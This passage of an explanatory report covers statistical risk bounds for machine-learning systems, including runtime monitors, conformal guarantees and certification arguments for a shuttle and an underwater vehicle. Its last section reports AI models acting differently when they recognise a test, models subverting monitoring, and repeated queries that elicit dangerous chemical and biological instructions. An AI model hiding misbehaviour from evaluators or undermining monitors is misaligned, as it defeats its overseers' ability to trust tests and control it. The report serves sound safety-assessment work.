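Alarms can also help to estimate how often conditions are unfamiliar. Torpmann-Hagen, Halvorsen and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems*, combine them with test results in an event tree, a diagram of possible events that nuclear and aerospace engineers use to calculate risk. The first branch separates familiar inputs from shifted ones, and the next separates correct from incorrect answers. If *p* is the share of shifted inputs,

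accuracy = (1 − *p*) × accuracy on familiar inputs + *p* × accuracy on shifted inputs.

The two accuracies come from labelled test data. To estimate *p* without labels, the method starts from the share *t* of recent inputs that triggered an alarm. If the detector flags a share *h* of shifted inputs and a share *f* of familiar ones, then *t* = *hp* + *f*(1 − *p*), so

*p* = (*t* − *f*) / (*h* − *f*).

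Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues tried the method on five image datasets, mixing familiar and shifted images in different proportions. "Balanced accuracy" in the table is the average of the detector's success rates on shifted and familiar inputs, for the best of six detectors:

| Dataset | Accuracy, familiar | Accuracy, shifted | Detector's balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCT (camera traps in different places) | 91% | 31% | 89% |
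| NICO++ (objects in different settings) | 94% | 24–27% | 90% |
| Office-31 (different cameras) | 39% | 5% | 89% |
| Office-Home (photographs, art, clip art) | 40% | 11–30% | 61% |
| Polyps (colonoscopies from different centres) | 87% | 33–74% | 75% |

The estimates were typically within 1 to 10 percentage points of the true accuracy. When shifted images were rare, the method was usually no better than assuming that the accuracy on familiar images applied to all images, but when they were common, its error was often at least ten times smaller. The errors were larger for Office-Home and the polyp images because the method uses a single accuracy for all shifted inputs. A hospital that measured 71% accuracy on images from one centre and then received only images from the centre where accuracy was 33% would overestimate accuracy by 38 points.

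For the polyps, Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues also assigned a cost to each outcome, such as $6,735 for a missed polyp, and compared the system with manual checks at $1,925 per patient. The system became more expensive than manual checks once about 40% of inputs were shifted, or about 90% if flagged images went to a clinician.

These results are estimates, not bounds, and they assume that *h* and *f* are the same in use as in testing. Suppose *h* was 90% and *f* was 10% in testing, and 26% of the inputs in use trigger an alarm. The estimated share of shifted inputs is then 20%, which gives an accuracy of 79% for the camera traps. If the new shifts are harder to spot and *h* is really 50%, the true share is 40% and the accuracy is 67%. An assessor who can defend a range of 50% to 90% for *h* can report an accuracy of 67% to 79%, provided the other rates are right and she allows separately for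 sampling error.

### Guarantees that need exchangeable data

Conformal prediction gives any model, however poor, a guaranteed error rate. Huang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling Calibration via Conformalized Credal Inference*, use it to build credal sets for a small model that runs on a device, with a larger model as the reference. They run both models on *n* calibration inputs and measure the distance between their predictions on each. The allowed distance is the *k*th smallest of these distances, where *k* is (*n* + 1)(1 − ε) rounded up. With *n* = 99 and ε = 0.1, it is the 90th smallest. For a new input, the credal set contains every distribution within the allowed distance of the small model's prediction.

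If the new input comes from the same source as the 99 others, its distance is equally likely to hold any of the 100 ranks, so there is at least a 90% chance that its distance is within the limit and the set contains the larger model's prediction. This requires the data to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling the old and new inputs would not change their joint probability. If the calibration inputs are all clear images and the new one is foggy, the new distance may nearly always be the largest. The guarantee covers only the larger model's prediction. If both models predict with high confidence that a foggy road is empty when it isn't, the set can contain that prediction and omit the correct answer.

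Conformal guarantees hold only on average over possible calibration samples, so they are weaker than a confidence bound. With 999 calibration examples, a conformal method can guarantee an average error rate of at most 0.001. But the error rate for the assessor's own sample can have a 37% chance of exceeding 0.001. Showing with 95% confidence that a pfd is at most 0.001 takes 2,995 tests without a failure.

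Reweighting the calibration examples, as Park and colleagues did for changes in image style, can restore a guarantee after the mix of inputs changes. If only the correct answers have changed, every weight is 1 and reweighting has no effect.

Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, tested both situations with a classifier that sorts users' requests by intent and answers only when its score is high enough. The target precision, the share of its answers that are correct, was 90%. They changed the mix by raising the share of out-of-scope requests to 30%, and changed the behaviour by turning some of the confident correct answers into errors without altering the requests.

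| Change | Response | Precision | Share answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% out of scope | Keep the old threshold | 75.3% | not stated |
| 30% out of scope | Reweight with the exact shares | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| 30% out of scope | Reweight with estimated shares | 86.7% | 68.7% |
| Behaviour, 5% severity | Recalibrate on new labels | 91.3% | 51.7% |
| Behaviour, 10% severity | Recalibrate on new labels | no certificate | 0% |

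Reweighting worked when the new mix was known exactly, but it left more than half the requests unanswered. With an estimated mix, precision missed the target. After the change of behaviour, only new labels helped, and at the higher severity no threshold could be certified for the classifier.

Rejecting more inputs also leaves fewer accepted examples with which to certify precision. Priye and colleagues calculate that with fifty groups of requests and a true error rate of 5%, each group needs 450 accepted examples for an 80% chance of certifying 90% precision. If the true error rate is 9%, each group needs 13,407.

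The same study also tested a monitor that watched for changes and obtained correct labels for 5% of the traffic. Within 2,000 probes, it detected only 11.3% of a 2.5% change in behaviour, which presumably means it raised an alarm in 11.3% of the runs. Rare failures are even harder to track. To have an 80% chance of noticing that the probability of failure on demand has doubled from 0.001 to 0.002, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, an assessor needs about 9,000 labelled demands, and the system will have failed on about 18 of them.

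### A robot that declines to act

*BOKBO* (Singh, Happi et al., 2026) applies a conformal rule to a simulated robot arm. The robot's control model proposes several actions, and a scoring rule picks the best. A small predictor, trained separately on camera images and other data, then estimates whether the chosen action is unsafe, meaning mainly that it would use too much force. If the estimate is above a threshold, the robot does nothing. Without this check, 8.6% of actions were unsafe, compared with a target of 5%. Singh and colleagues repeated the experiment with many random splits of the data into training, calibration and test sets.

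| Change after calibration | Unsafe share of executed actions (median) | Divisions that met the target | Share executed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7% | 86% | 78% |
| Higher sampling temperature | 4.1% | 81% | 71% |
| Five objects absent from calibration | 3.8% | 78% | 69% |
| A different set of tasks | 4.4% | 79% | 72% |
| More noise in the proposed actions | 8.7% | 34% | 84% |

According to the abstract, the bound held under four shifts, but the results list only four shifts and show it holding under three. Even for those three, "held" means that the median was below 5%, and about a fifth of the divisions exceeded 5%. The bound failed when the noise was raised to 0.25, just above the calibrated range of 0.02 to 0.20. The robot should have declined more often under this shift, but it executed a larger share of actions than under any other condition.

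The calibration rule supports a weaker claim than the theorem states. It limits the share of all decisions that are both executed and unsafe, whereas the theorem limits the unsafe share of executed actions. If 5% of all decisions are executed and unsafe, and the robot executes 78% of them, then 6.4% of executed actions are unsafe. Any assessor who bounds the risk of a system with a monitor has to choose whether to measure it over all decisions or only over executed actions.

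Singh and colleagues also tested the control model's confidence and the disagreement among its proposed actions, two signals that were already available. Both had a correlation of 0.98 with the amount of noise the researchers had added to make the proposals differ. Their correlations with unsafe actions were only −0.05 and −0.01, compared with −0.38 for the trained predictor. When the proposals differed because of the model's random sampling instead of added noise, these correlations strengthened to −0.25 and −0.20. An uncertainty signal can therefore measure something unrelated to safety, and researchers can detect this only by comparing it with actual failures.

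### When runtime evidence may enter the bound

The simplest way to include a monitor in a risk bound is to test the model, the monitor and the backup together as one system. A test counts as a failure only if the combination fails, so the assessor does not have to interpret the uncertainty values. The earlier bounds for a changed mix of demands still apply, as long as the combination's failure rate on each kind of demand stays the same. They fully account for the failures the monitor prevents on the kinds of demand tested.

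For new kinds of demand, the assessor needs an upper bound on the monitor's miss rate *m*. If the monitor catches all of 59 independent new demands, *m* is at most 5% with 95% confidence, so for *u* = 0.01 the term *um* is at most 0.0005. The 59 must fairly represent the new demands where the system is used. If 1% of demands there are new, collecting 59 takes about 5,900 records. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues suggest adding noise to familiar images if no shifted ones are available, but success on noisy images is little evidence that the monitor will catch an unexpected vehicle. Without a fair sample, the assessor has to set *m* to 1, and the monitor does not lower the bound even though it may still prevent accidents.

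Sensors that measure known conditions are easier to justify. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, describe a self-parking car that uses a probabilistic model to update its confidence in the object detector as readings of lighting, rain, fog and speed change. Such readings can tighten a risk bound by narrowing the credal set of possible mixes of conditions, or by letting the system avoid conditions where it performs badly. The failure rate in each condition still has to come from tests, and the calculation has to include the sensors' errors.

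Inputs alone do not show whether the correct answers have changed, so the assessor also needs labelled outcomes from deployment or a justified limit on how far the failure rate could have changed.

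## How does an interval support a certification decision?

A certification authority must either approve a system, perhaps with conditions, or refuse it. Suppose a developer wants approval for a driverless shuttle on a fixed route. Each obstacle in the shuttle's path is a demand, and the shuttle fails if it doesn't stop in time. The authority requires a pfd of at most 0.001. (All figures for the shuttle are invented.) The developer has a test record and a limit on how much the route differs from the test track, and needs an argument that connects them to the requirement.

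### A claim tree

The top claim is that the pfd in use is at most 0.001. It needs four subclaims, each with its own evidence:

| Subclaim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The pfd under test conditions is at most 0.0003 | 15,349 independent tests without a failure, for 99% confidence | A failure; many runs of nearly the same scenario |
| Within the approved conditions, no event is more than three times as likely in use as in testing | Counts of obstacles, weather and light on the route; trials that compare failure rates on the route and the track | A rarely tested condition that becomes common; a smeared lens that the counts don't show |
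| At most 1 demand in 10,000 arises outside the approved conditions | 46,050 logged demands, none of them outside, for 99% confidence; an automatic stop in thick fog | A broken fog sensor; roadworks that change the route |
| The evidence is sound | Planted failures that the checks detect; proof that the tested version is the one in use | Labels that repeat the detector's mistakes; a software update after the tests |

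If the shuttle fails on every demand outside the approved conditions, its pfd is at most

0.0001 + 0.9999 × 3 × 0.0003 = 0.0009999,

which only just meets the target. A developer who can defend a factor of ten, but not three, would have to show a tested pfd of 0.00009. That takes about 51,000 tests.

The assessor also assigns a doubt to each subclaim: 0.01 to each of the two with 99% confidence levels, 0.05 to the factor of three, and 0.02 to the soundness of the evidence. The first two figures treat confidence levels as probabilities, which requires a prior. The top claim needs all four subclaims, so her doubt about it is at most the sum, 0.09, and she is at least 91% confident that the pfd is at most 0.001.

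### From confidence to risk

An authority that wants to predict accidents needs to know how likely the shuttle is to fail on the next demand. Bishop and colleagues calculate the worst case for an assessor who holds with doubt *x* that the pfd is at most *p*, and states nothing else. The most pessimistic distribution puts the weight 1 − *x* at *p* and the weight *x* on a system that always fails. The probability of failure on a random demand is then

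(1 − *x*)*p* + *x* = *x* + *p* − *xp*.

| Claimed pfd | Confidence | Probability of failure on the next demand, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 91% (the shuttle) | 0.091 |
| 0.001 | 99% | 0.011 |
| 0.0001 | 99% | 0.010 |
| 0.0001 | 99.91% | 0.001 |

Claiming a ten times lower pfd at the same 99% confidence hardly helps, because most of the bound comes from the 1% doubt. According to Bishop and colleagues, some of the reasoning about the Sizewell B protection software seemed to be that reasonable confidence in 10<sup>−4</sup> made it safe to treat 10<sup>−3</sup> as the true value. The last row shows that this requires 99.91% confidence in 10<sup>−4</sup>, far more than "reasonably confident" suggests.

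The formula is pessimistic because it uses only the assessor's confidence in a single bound on the pfd. After 4,602 passes, a uniform prior gives 99% confidence that the pfd is at most 0.001, but the probability of failure on the next demand is only 1/4,604, or about 0.0002. Doubt that comes only from the limited number of tests adds little risk, because a system that always fails could not have passed them. Doubt about whether the tests are relevant or the checks work is more serious, because passes on irrelevant tests or from faulty checks do not rule out a very high pfd.

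### Reducing the effect of doubt

Failure-free operation in the place of use is the most direct remedy. After *n* such demands, the worst case no longer has any weight on a system that always fails. Bishop and colleagues prove that it still has two points, with the doubtful weight now at some pfd *z* above *p*. The probability of failure on the next demand is

[(1 − *x*)(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>*p* + *x*(1 − *z*)<sup>*n*</sup>*z*] / [(1 − *x*)(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> + *x*(1 − *z*)<sup>*n*</sup>],

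for whichever *z* makes it largest. In their example, an assessor is 99% confident that the pfd is at most 0.0005. The bound is 0.0105 before any operation and 0.00057 after only 50 demands without a failure.

A simple backup can also limit how bad the system could be. If the backup fails on at most a share *c* of demands even when the main system always fails, the pfd of the two together cannot exceed *c*, and the bound becomes (1 − *x*)*p* + *xc*. For the shuttle, with *x* = 0.09:

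| Additional evidence | Probability of failure on the next demand, at most |
|---|---|
| None | 0.091 |
| 100 failure-free demands on the route | 0.00135 |
| 1,000 failure-free demands on the route | 0.00104 |
| A backup that limits the pfd to 0.01 | 0.0018 |
| The same backup, with a doubt of 0.01 about that limit | 0.0117 |

The last row allows for a 1% chance that the backup does not work as claimed, which adds almost 0.01 to the risk. A trial on the route with a safety driver reduces the doubt about relevance, unlike more runs on the test track. The demands on the route must represent later use, and someone must notice every failure.

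The assessor may also believe that the system might have no faults. If the assessor is 99% confident that the failure probability is at most *p* = 0.001, a 50% chance of no faults by itself lowers the bound only from 0.0110 to 0.0105. But it allows the bound to fall below *p* after a long record without failures, which is otherwise impossible.

The same system faces every demand, so its estimated probability of failure on one demand is a poor basis for calculations about many. Bishop and colleagues warn against raising 1 − 0.011 to the power of 1,000 to find the chance of surviving 1,000 demands. That gives 0.00002, but it assumes that each demand goes to a different system, drawn at random from those the assessor considers possible. In the worst case, there is a 99% chance that the system's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is 0.001, so the chance that it survives all 1,000 demands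 is 0.99 × 0.999<sup>1,000</sup>, or about 0.36.

### An underwater vehicle

Dong and colleagues work through every step from a hazard to a bound on a classifier for a simulated underwater vehicle. The vehicle inspects equipment such as pipes and gas tanks, avoids obstacles and returns to a docking cage. It uses a YOLOv3 detector to recognise six kinds of object.

Engineers start with what the mission requires, such as keeping a safe distance from the equipment. In a hazard study, they then work out what happens if data between two parts of the system are late, wrong or missing. For example, a misclassified object could lead the path planner to steer too close to a pipe. A fault tree connects such causes to the accident with AND and OR gates. They can work up the tree to find the probability of an accident, or down it to find how reliable each component must be.

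Suppose the authority allows a 0.001 chance per mission that the vehicle comes too close, and the developer reserves half of it for misclassification. The vehicle approaches 20 objects per mission, and an acoustic sensor fails to detect the danger in a tenth of the cases where the classifier is wrong. The classifier's pfd must then satisfy 20 × 0.1 × pfd ≤ 0.0005, so it can be at most 0.00025. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 12,000 tests without a failure. Upper bounds on the probabilities of the causes give an upper bound on the probability of the accident, because raising any probability in such a tree never makes the accident less likely.

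These numbers are invented, because Dong and colleagues do not set any. They would derive the target from the record of human divers and operators of remotely controlled vehicles. They find that such data may not exist, and urge the industry to collect them. Their safety argument represents the required bound with a symbol and gives it no value, so they cannot conclude that the vehicle passes.

They then estimate the classifier's pfd cell by cell, weighting each cell's failure rate by its share of use. If the estimate has standard deviation σ, the 97.5% upper bound is the estimate plus 1.96σ. The table gives the results for three artificial problems in which each input is a pair of numbers:

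| Problem | Error on test data | Estimated pfd | Reported upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 1.80% | 0.489% | 0.490% |
| Sparse training data | 8.00% | 0.829% | 0.832% |
| Dense training data | 0.79% | 0.525% | 0.525% |

All three upper bounds are below the error on test data. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the classifiers' robustness, meaning that small changes to an input rarely change the answer. But they also assume that their data follow the operational profile. If the test data do too, the test error estimates the same pfd directly, and the bounds look far too low. A likely cause is that the method counts consistent errors in cells without data as successes, and the gap is largest where data are sparse.

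The intervals also seem too narrow. For the main example, Dong and colleagues report a variance of 0.000004, so σ is 0.002 and the upper bound should be 0.88%. The reported bounds match their formula only if the column of variances contains standard deviations. The calculation also assumes that errors in different cells are independent, but the method for estimating the profile smooths the data over a width of about 50 cells. If the shares of neighbouring cells are all too low, their errors do not cancel.

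For the underwater vehicle, the method compresses each image to eight numbers and tests a random sample of small regions around the images. Its confidence bound accounts for the sampling of those regions, but not for uncertainty in the profile or in each region's failure rate. Dong and colleagues plot the estimates but give no final figure. They find that adversarial training, which uses images altered to cause mistakes, makes the detector more reliable by their measure. In a similar study of a ground vehicle, adversarial training lowered the average detection precision on test images from 99% to 80%, and they warn that such a large drop can make a detector less reliable overall.

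The safety argument has other gaps. To simplify the calculation, Dong and colleagues removed images with more than one kind of object, so the result does not cover scenes such as an oil barrel next to a pipe. Their argument covers only classification, not locating objects, detecting them in time or tracking them, which they leave to future work. They state these limits and seven assumptions behind the method. They include each assumption in their argument template as a claim that an assessor has to justify.

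### What current rules ask for

Certification rules differ in whether they require a numerical risk estimate, and few require a statement of how certain it is. IEC 61508 assigns safety functions to safety integrity levels, the strictest of which requires a probability of failure on demand below 10<sup>−4</sup>. Its guidance on statistical testing relates the number of tests to a confidence level, but Bishop and colleagues found in 2011 that the standard does not specify the confidence required for each integrity level. An assessor can support a claim under IEC 61508 with an upper bound, but has to agree on the confidence level with the authority.

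The UK's nuclear safety principles put more emphasis on confidence. They require a team independent of the supplier to check the finished software, and they require an independent assessment of the test programme. If the production process has weaknesses, the developer must compensate for them. A British defence standard, Def Stan 00-56, describes high, medium and low confidence in words. Neither produces an interval, but both address the doubts about soundness that a count of tests leaves out.

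UL 4600 requires a safety case for an autonomous product but sets no risk threshold that the product must meet, so a developer can use an interval as evidence. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues note in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) that the standard also requires developers to monitor whether the safety case remains valid in operation.

ISO 21448 covers hazards in road vehicles that arise without any fault, for example when a camera works as designed but cannot see through fog. It requires developers to set criteria for acceptable remaining risk but lets them choose the statistical method. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies to AI in road vehicles and treats representativeness as a property that datasets should have. A developer could support a claim of representativeness with a limit on the difference between test and use, such as the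 shuttle's factor of three. An assessor could use that limit to calculate bounds on the risk, but could not calculate them from a statement that the data are "sufficiently representative".

In aviation, some flight-critical systems must have a failure probability of at most 10<sup>−9</sup> per hour. Showing this with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about 340,000 years of operation without a failure, so approval depends heavily on how engineers developed the system. For machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper asks applicants for quantified bounds on generalisation, meaning how well a model performs on data it was not trained on. Such bounds normally assume that the new data come from the same distribution as the old, so they can support the claim about the tested pfd, but the claim about the difference between test and use needs separate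 evidence.

AMLAS, a method for building a safety case for a machine learning component, shows in detail where an interval would fit. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) apply it to a stop-sign detector. They require the detector to find a stop sign in 95% of the video frames taken within 80 metres of the sign. They then translate this and two other requirements into a minimum mean average precision of 0.90, which the detector must also reach in rain, fog and other difficult conditions.

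These thresholds are single numbers that leave the risk uncertain. If the detector misses 5% of frames, it might miss an occasional frame of every sign and still find every sign, or it might miss every frame of one sign in twenty. If every sign appears in the same number of frames, the share of signs missed completely can be anything from 0 to 5%. The average precision combines missed signs, false alarms and position errors, so it is an even poorer guide to how often the vehicle will drive past a stop sign.

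Paterson and colleagues deliberately include a higher proportion of difficult cases in the final test data than occurs in use, so an assessor must reweight the results before using them to estimate a pfd. Their list of conditions has four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscured signs and damaged signs, giving 1,728 combinations. If the mix in use is unknown, bounding the failure rate at 5% with 95% confidence requires 59 failure-free images of each combination, or about 102,000 in total, although some combinations may be impossible.

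An assessor could use such a calculation, with a limit on how much the mix of cases changes between testing and deployment, to support a claim in the AMLAS argument that the test data are sufficient to check a requirement in the operating context. Paterson and colleagues let the developer choose the form of that evidence.

### Keeping the claim valid

Approval depends on claims about future use, so the operator has to check whether those claims remain true. A safety performance indicator is a measurement paired with a threshold, such as "at most 1 demand in 10,000 arises outside the approved conditions". If the measurement crosses the threshold, the corresponding claim is in doubt. Useful indicators give a warning before an accident happens.

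Laxman, Jiby and colleagues (2025), in *From Uncertainty Representation to Safety Performance Monitoring for Operational Safety Assurance*, use Dempster-Shafer theory to decide which claims need an indicator. Experts rate each basic claim on two scales from 0 to 1: a decision *D*, where 0 means reject and 1 means accept, and a confidence *C*, which measures how much information they have. These become

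belief = *D* − (1 − *C*)/2, disbelief = (1 + *C*)/2 − *D*, uncertainty = 1 − *C*.

If either of the first two is negative, the method adjusts *D* to make that value zero. It then multiplies the beliefs to get the belief in the top claim.

Their example is a function that steers a car through roadworks. It has five basic claims:

| Claim | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car detects objects early enough | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
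| The controller plans paths that avoid collisions | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| The controller minimises errors | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 |
| The steering and speed variables are well defined | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| The developers analysed varying road conditions | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Top claim: the car passes roadworks safely | 0.017 | 0.548 | 0.435 |

For every basic claim with an uncertainty above 0.2, Laxman and colleagues list reasons to doubt the claim and look for evidence against each reason. Where only data from the road can settle a doubt, they define an indicator. The four indicators are how often the car first detects an object too late, how often the controller's output hits its upper limit, how often it hits its lower limit, and how often an emergency manoeuvre starts although the car has not identified the scenario.

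The method makes clear why each indicator is there, unlike a general list of things to monitor. But selecting claims only by their uncertainty can miss a bad one. If the experts have plenty of information (*C* = 0.9) and nearly reject a claim (*D* = 0.1), its disbelief is 0.85 and its uncertainty only 0.1, so the method would not select it. Setting a separate limit for each claim also ignores how doubts accumulate across claims. Even if road data proved all three selected claims beyond doubt, belief in the top claim would rise only to 0.65 × 0.80 = 0.52.

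Laxman and colleagues do not give numerical thresholds for the indicators, and plan to collect road data later. A threshold should come from the claim it protects. In the shuttle's case, the operator can monitor how common each condition is. If heavy rain turns out to be four times as common as in the tests, the bound rises from 0.001 to

0.0001 + 0.9999 × 4 × 0.0003 = 0.0013,

and the top claim no longer has enough support. The operator can then stop the service in heavy rain until the developer has run more tests in it.

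Warning signs are more frequent than failures, so changes in them show up sooner. Noticing that late detections have doubled from 1% to 2% takes about 900 labelled demands, a tenth of the number needed to notice that the probability of failure on demand has doubled from 0.001 to 0.002. The operator still has to show that late detections are related to failures. If the car never detects an object, the log contains no detection time, so the count omits these worst cases unless someone finds them in another way.

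### Can an interval be too cautious?

Developers can object that wide intervals keep useful systems out of service. Bishop and colleagues consider *x* + *p* − *xp* too conservative to be useful without operating evidence. An authority that required a statistical bound of 10<sup>−9</sup> per hour before approving any flight-critical software would have approved none. Refusing a system also does harm if the system it would replace is more dangerous.

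An authority can accept a wide interval if it chooses a suitable target. Dong and colleagues mention the principle that a new system must be at least as safe as comparable existing ones, which French law applies to railways. Suppose a shuttle's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is between 0 and 0.002, and that of the minibuses it would replace is between 0.003 and 0.005. The shuttle can't be shown to meet an absolute limit of 0.001, but it is safer than the minibuses because its highest possible pfd is below their lowest. If the two intervals overlapped, the authority could allow a supervised trial, or approve the shuttle only for the conditions with the best evidence.

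A narrow interval can be more harmful than a wide one, because it can lead an authority to approve a system without knowing what assumptions the approval depends on. Dong and colleagues' upper bound of 0.490% looks precise, although the classifier was wrong on 1.8% of the test data. Leaving the doubt about relevance out of the shuttle's safety case would raise confidence from 91% to 96% without making the shuttle any safer. The safety case must include that doubt for the authority to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

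How far to narrow an interval depends partly on cost. UK law requires risks to be as low as reasonably practicable, and members of a nuclear safety study group suggested a matching rule for confidence, "As Confident As Reasonably Practicable". No regulator had adopted it when Bishop and colleagues wrote about it. Under such a rule, the shuttle's developer would have to run the first 1,000 supervised demands on the route, which lower the worst-case risk from 0.091 to 0.00104. Another 9,000 demands could lower it only to 0.001, because the assessor has made no claim about pfds below that level. The authority could therefore reasonably let the service open without the additional demands.

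## Can the same bounds be given for general-purpose AI models?

The shuttle's assessor could count the obstacles on one route and test one version of one vehicle for one kind of failure. A general-purpose model, such as the language model behind a chatbot or a coding agent, has no fixed route. A safety case covers deployment "in a given context" (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), but people use these models in contexts their developers never considered. The earlier methods need some combination of a list of demand classes, limits on how common each class is, failure rates that are the same in testing and in use, and a system that does not change.

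### Demands and their frequencies

The assessor first has to decide what counts as one demand. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic argued in a November 2026 paper that single-prompt tests may not reveal how a model behaves in real situations. If every step of a 500-step task had a failure probability of at most 0.0001, the whole task would have a failure probability of at most 0.05, whether or not the steps are independent. But single-prompt tests measure only the first step, and a model may give harmful information only after a user has gradually changed the context. Treating the whole conversation or task as one demand is safer, although each test then takes much longer.

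Any list of classes for such demands is probably incomplete. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways the existing evaluations had not captured, and the company paused access.

Developers can partly avoid needing a list, because they often have logs of what people ask. If they draw test demands at random from those logs, the simple formula for a clean record applies without any classes. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) hope that past queries represent future ones for many kinds of risk, but warn that users may find new uses for a model and that adversaries may adapt their queries to it.

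The average failure probability over all demands is the wrong quantity to bound when an adversary chooses the demands. Suppose a model passes ten tests on each of 1,000 kinds of harmful request. The 95% upper bound on its failure probability is 0.03% for the tested mix. If an attacker makes only one kind of request, only ten of the tests are relevant, and the bound is 26%.

The bounds also require the system to stay the same. After the pause, OpenAI built new evaluations, changed the model's training and added monitoring before it restored limited access, so the earlier test results come from a different system. OpenAI also wants evaluations to reflect the distribution and length of real tasks, and it builds adversarial evaluations from observed failures. An assessor would have to reweight the adversarial results before estimating a failure rate.

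An assessor might meet all these conditions for a narrow use, such as sorting a company's support requests with a frozen model, but would need a new argument if the same model were offered to the public.

### When a model can tell a test from real use

A language model receives the test as input, so its output can depend on whether that input looks like a test, whereas a road vehicle's brakes work the same way on a test track whether or not anyone is measuring them. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI studied this in September 2025. During an experimental training run, evaluation awareness, meaning signs in a model's written reasoning that it treated the situation as a test, rose from 2% to 20.6%. This awareness does not by itself make test results wrong, but the study also found that models took fewer covert actions when they showed it.

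A simple calculation shows what this could do to a bound. Suppose a model passes *N* tests and its reasoning treats a share *a* of them as tests. In the worst case, it would always behave well in those, so they provide no evidence about use. If the remaining tests represent use, the bound becomes

ln(1/α) / [(1 − *a*)*N*].

For 3,000 tests and 95% confidence:

| Share of tests recognised | Tests that still count | Upper bound on the failure probability |
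|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3,000 | 0.0010 |
| 2% | 2,940 | 0.0010 |
| 20.6% | 2,382 | 0.0013 |
| 90% | 300 | 0.010 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 |

This calculation is optimistic, so an awareness rate of 20.6% may be less harmless than it seems. The model's written reasoning may not mention everything that affects its behaviour, so the true rate could be higher. The recognised tests are also unlikely to be a random selection. A scenario in which a model could disable its own monitoring may look more artificial than a request to fix a spreadsheet. If the model recognises every scenario of that kind as a test, the assessor has no relevant tests of the most dangerous behaviour, regardless of how many ordinary tasks the model has completed.

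She then needs a separate limit δ on how much the failure rate can rise between testing and use for the same mix of tasks:

risk in use ≤ bound from the tests + δ.

This is a limit on change of behaviour, which matching the topics and lengths of real conversations does not provide.

One way to justify δ would be to make tests that nobody can distinguish from real use. A fixed model's behaviour depends only on what it receives, so its failure rate can differ between tests and use by at most *d*, the total variation distance between the two distributions of complete inputs. The best possible classifier would sort an equal mixture of tests and real tasks with accuracy (1 + *d*)/2. To show this way that δ is at most 0.001, the assessor would need to show that no classifier can do better than 50.05%. Measurements cannot easily show this, because the failure of one classifier does not rule out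 a better one. If some classifier reaches 75%, however, *d* is at least 0.5, which is too large for this argument to give a useful bound.

Developers can also use evidence from real use. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that developers must be able to make about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the mechanisms that align and control it. The claims are that training did not reward subversion, that strong evaluations suggest no propensity for it, that it never occurred during internal deployment, and that monitors would detect subversive reasoning.

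The last two claims together give a bound. If monitors detect at least a share *h* of attempts at subversion and flag none in *N* independent internal tasks, the rate of attempts is at most ln(1/α)/(*hN*) with confidence 1 − α. For a million tasks and *h* = 0.5, that is about six in a million with 95% confidence. If *h* could be as low as 0.01, the bound rises to about 300 in a million. To estimate *h*, the developer would have to plant examples of subversion, and these may be easier to detect than real attempts. The bound also covers only internal use, which doesn't include outside attackers or many kinds of task.

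### Failures too rare for the tests

Even if a model behaves identically in testing and use, the number of uses makes it hard to rule out failures. Jones and colleagues note that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. After 10,000 representative tests without a failure, the failure probability could still be 0.0003, which would mean about 300,000 failures in a billion uses. A tester would need about three billion tests without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the expected number of failures in a billion uses is at most one.

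Jones and colleagues try to forecast rare failures from far fewer queries. A language model's output is usually partly random, so the same query can produce a refusal on one attempt and dangerous instructions on another. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a query produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. Even if this probability is only 0.01, someone who repeats the query 300 times has a 95% chance of getting the behaviour at least once.

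Most of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and these maxima tend to grow in a regular way as the sample gets larger. Suppose one query in 100 has a probability of at least 10<sup>−6</sup>, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 10<sup>−4</sup>. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds. The method assumes that it shrinks by the same factor with each further tenfold increase:

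| Rarity of the query | Exponent | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6 | 0.000001 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.002 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.78 | 0.017 |

The first two rows are invented, and the others are calculated from them. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the sample. They justify its form with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Small errors grow as the trend continues. For example, if the second probability in the table were 0.00003 instead of 0.0001, the last would be 0.003 instead of 0.017.

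The method was tested on Claude models from 2024, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Samples of 100 to 1,000 queries were used to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a log-normal distribution to all the sampled queries, was too low 72% of the time. When 900 queries were used to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the first method came within a factor of ten for 86% of the misuse forecasts.

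These are point forecasts, not intervals, and Jones and colleagues leave uncertainty estimates to later work. As an upper bound, the forecast would have been too low in about a third of cases. Multiplying it by ten would have given a valid bound in at least 72% of cases, but the published averages do not show what multiplier would reach 95%.

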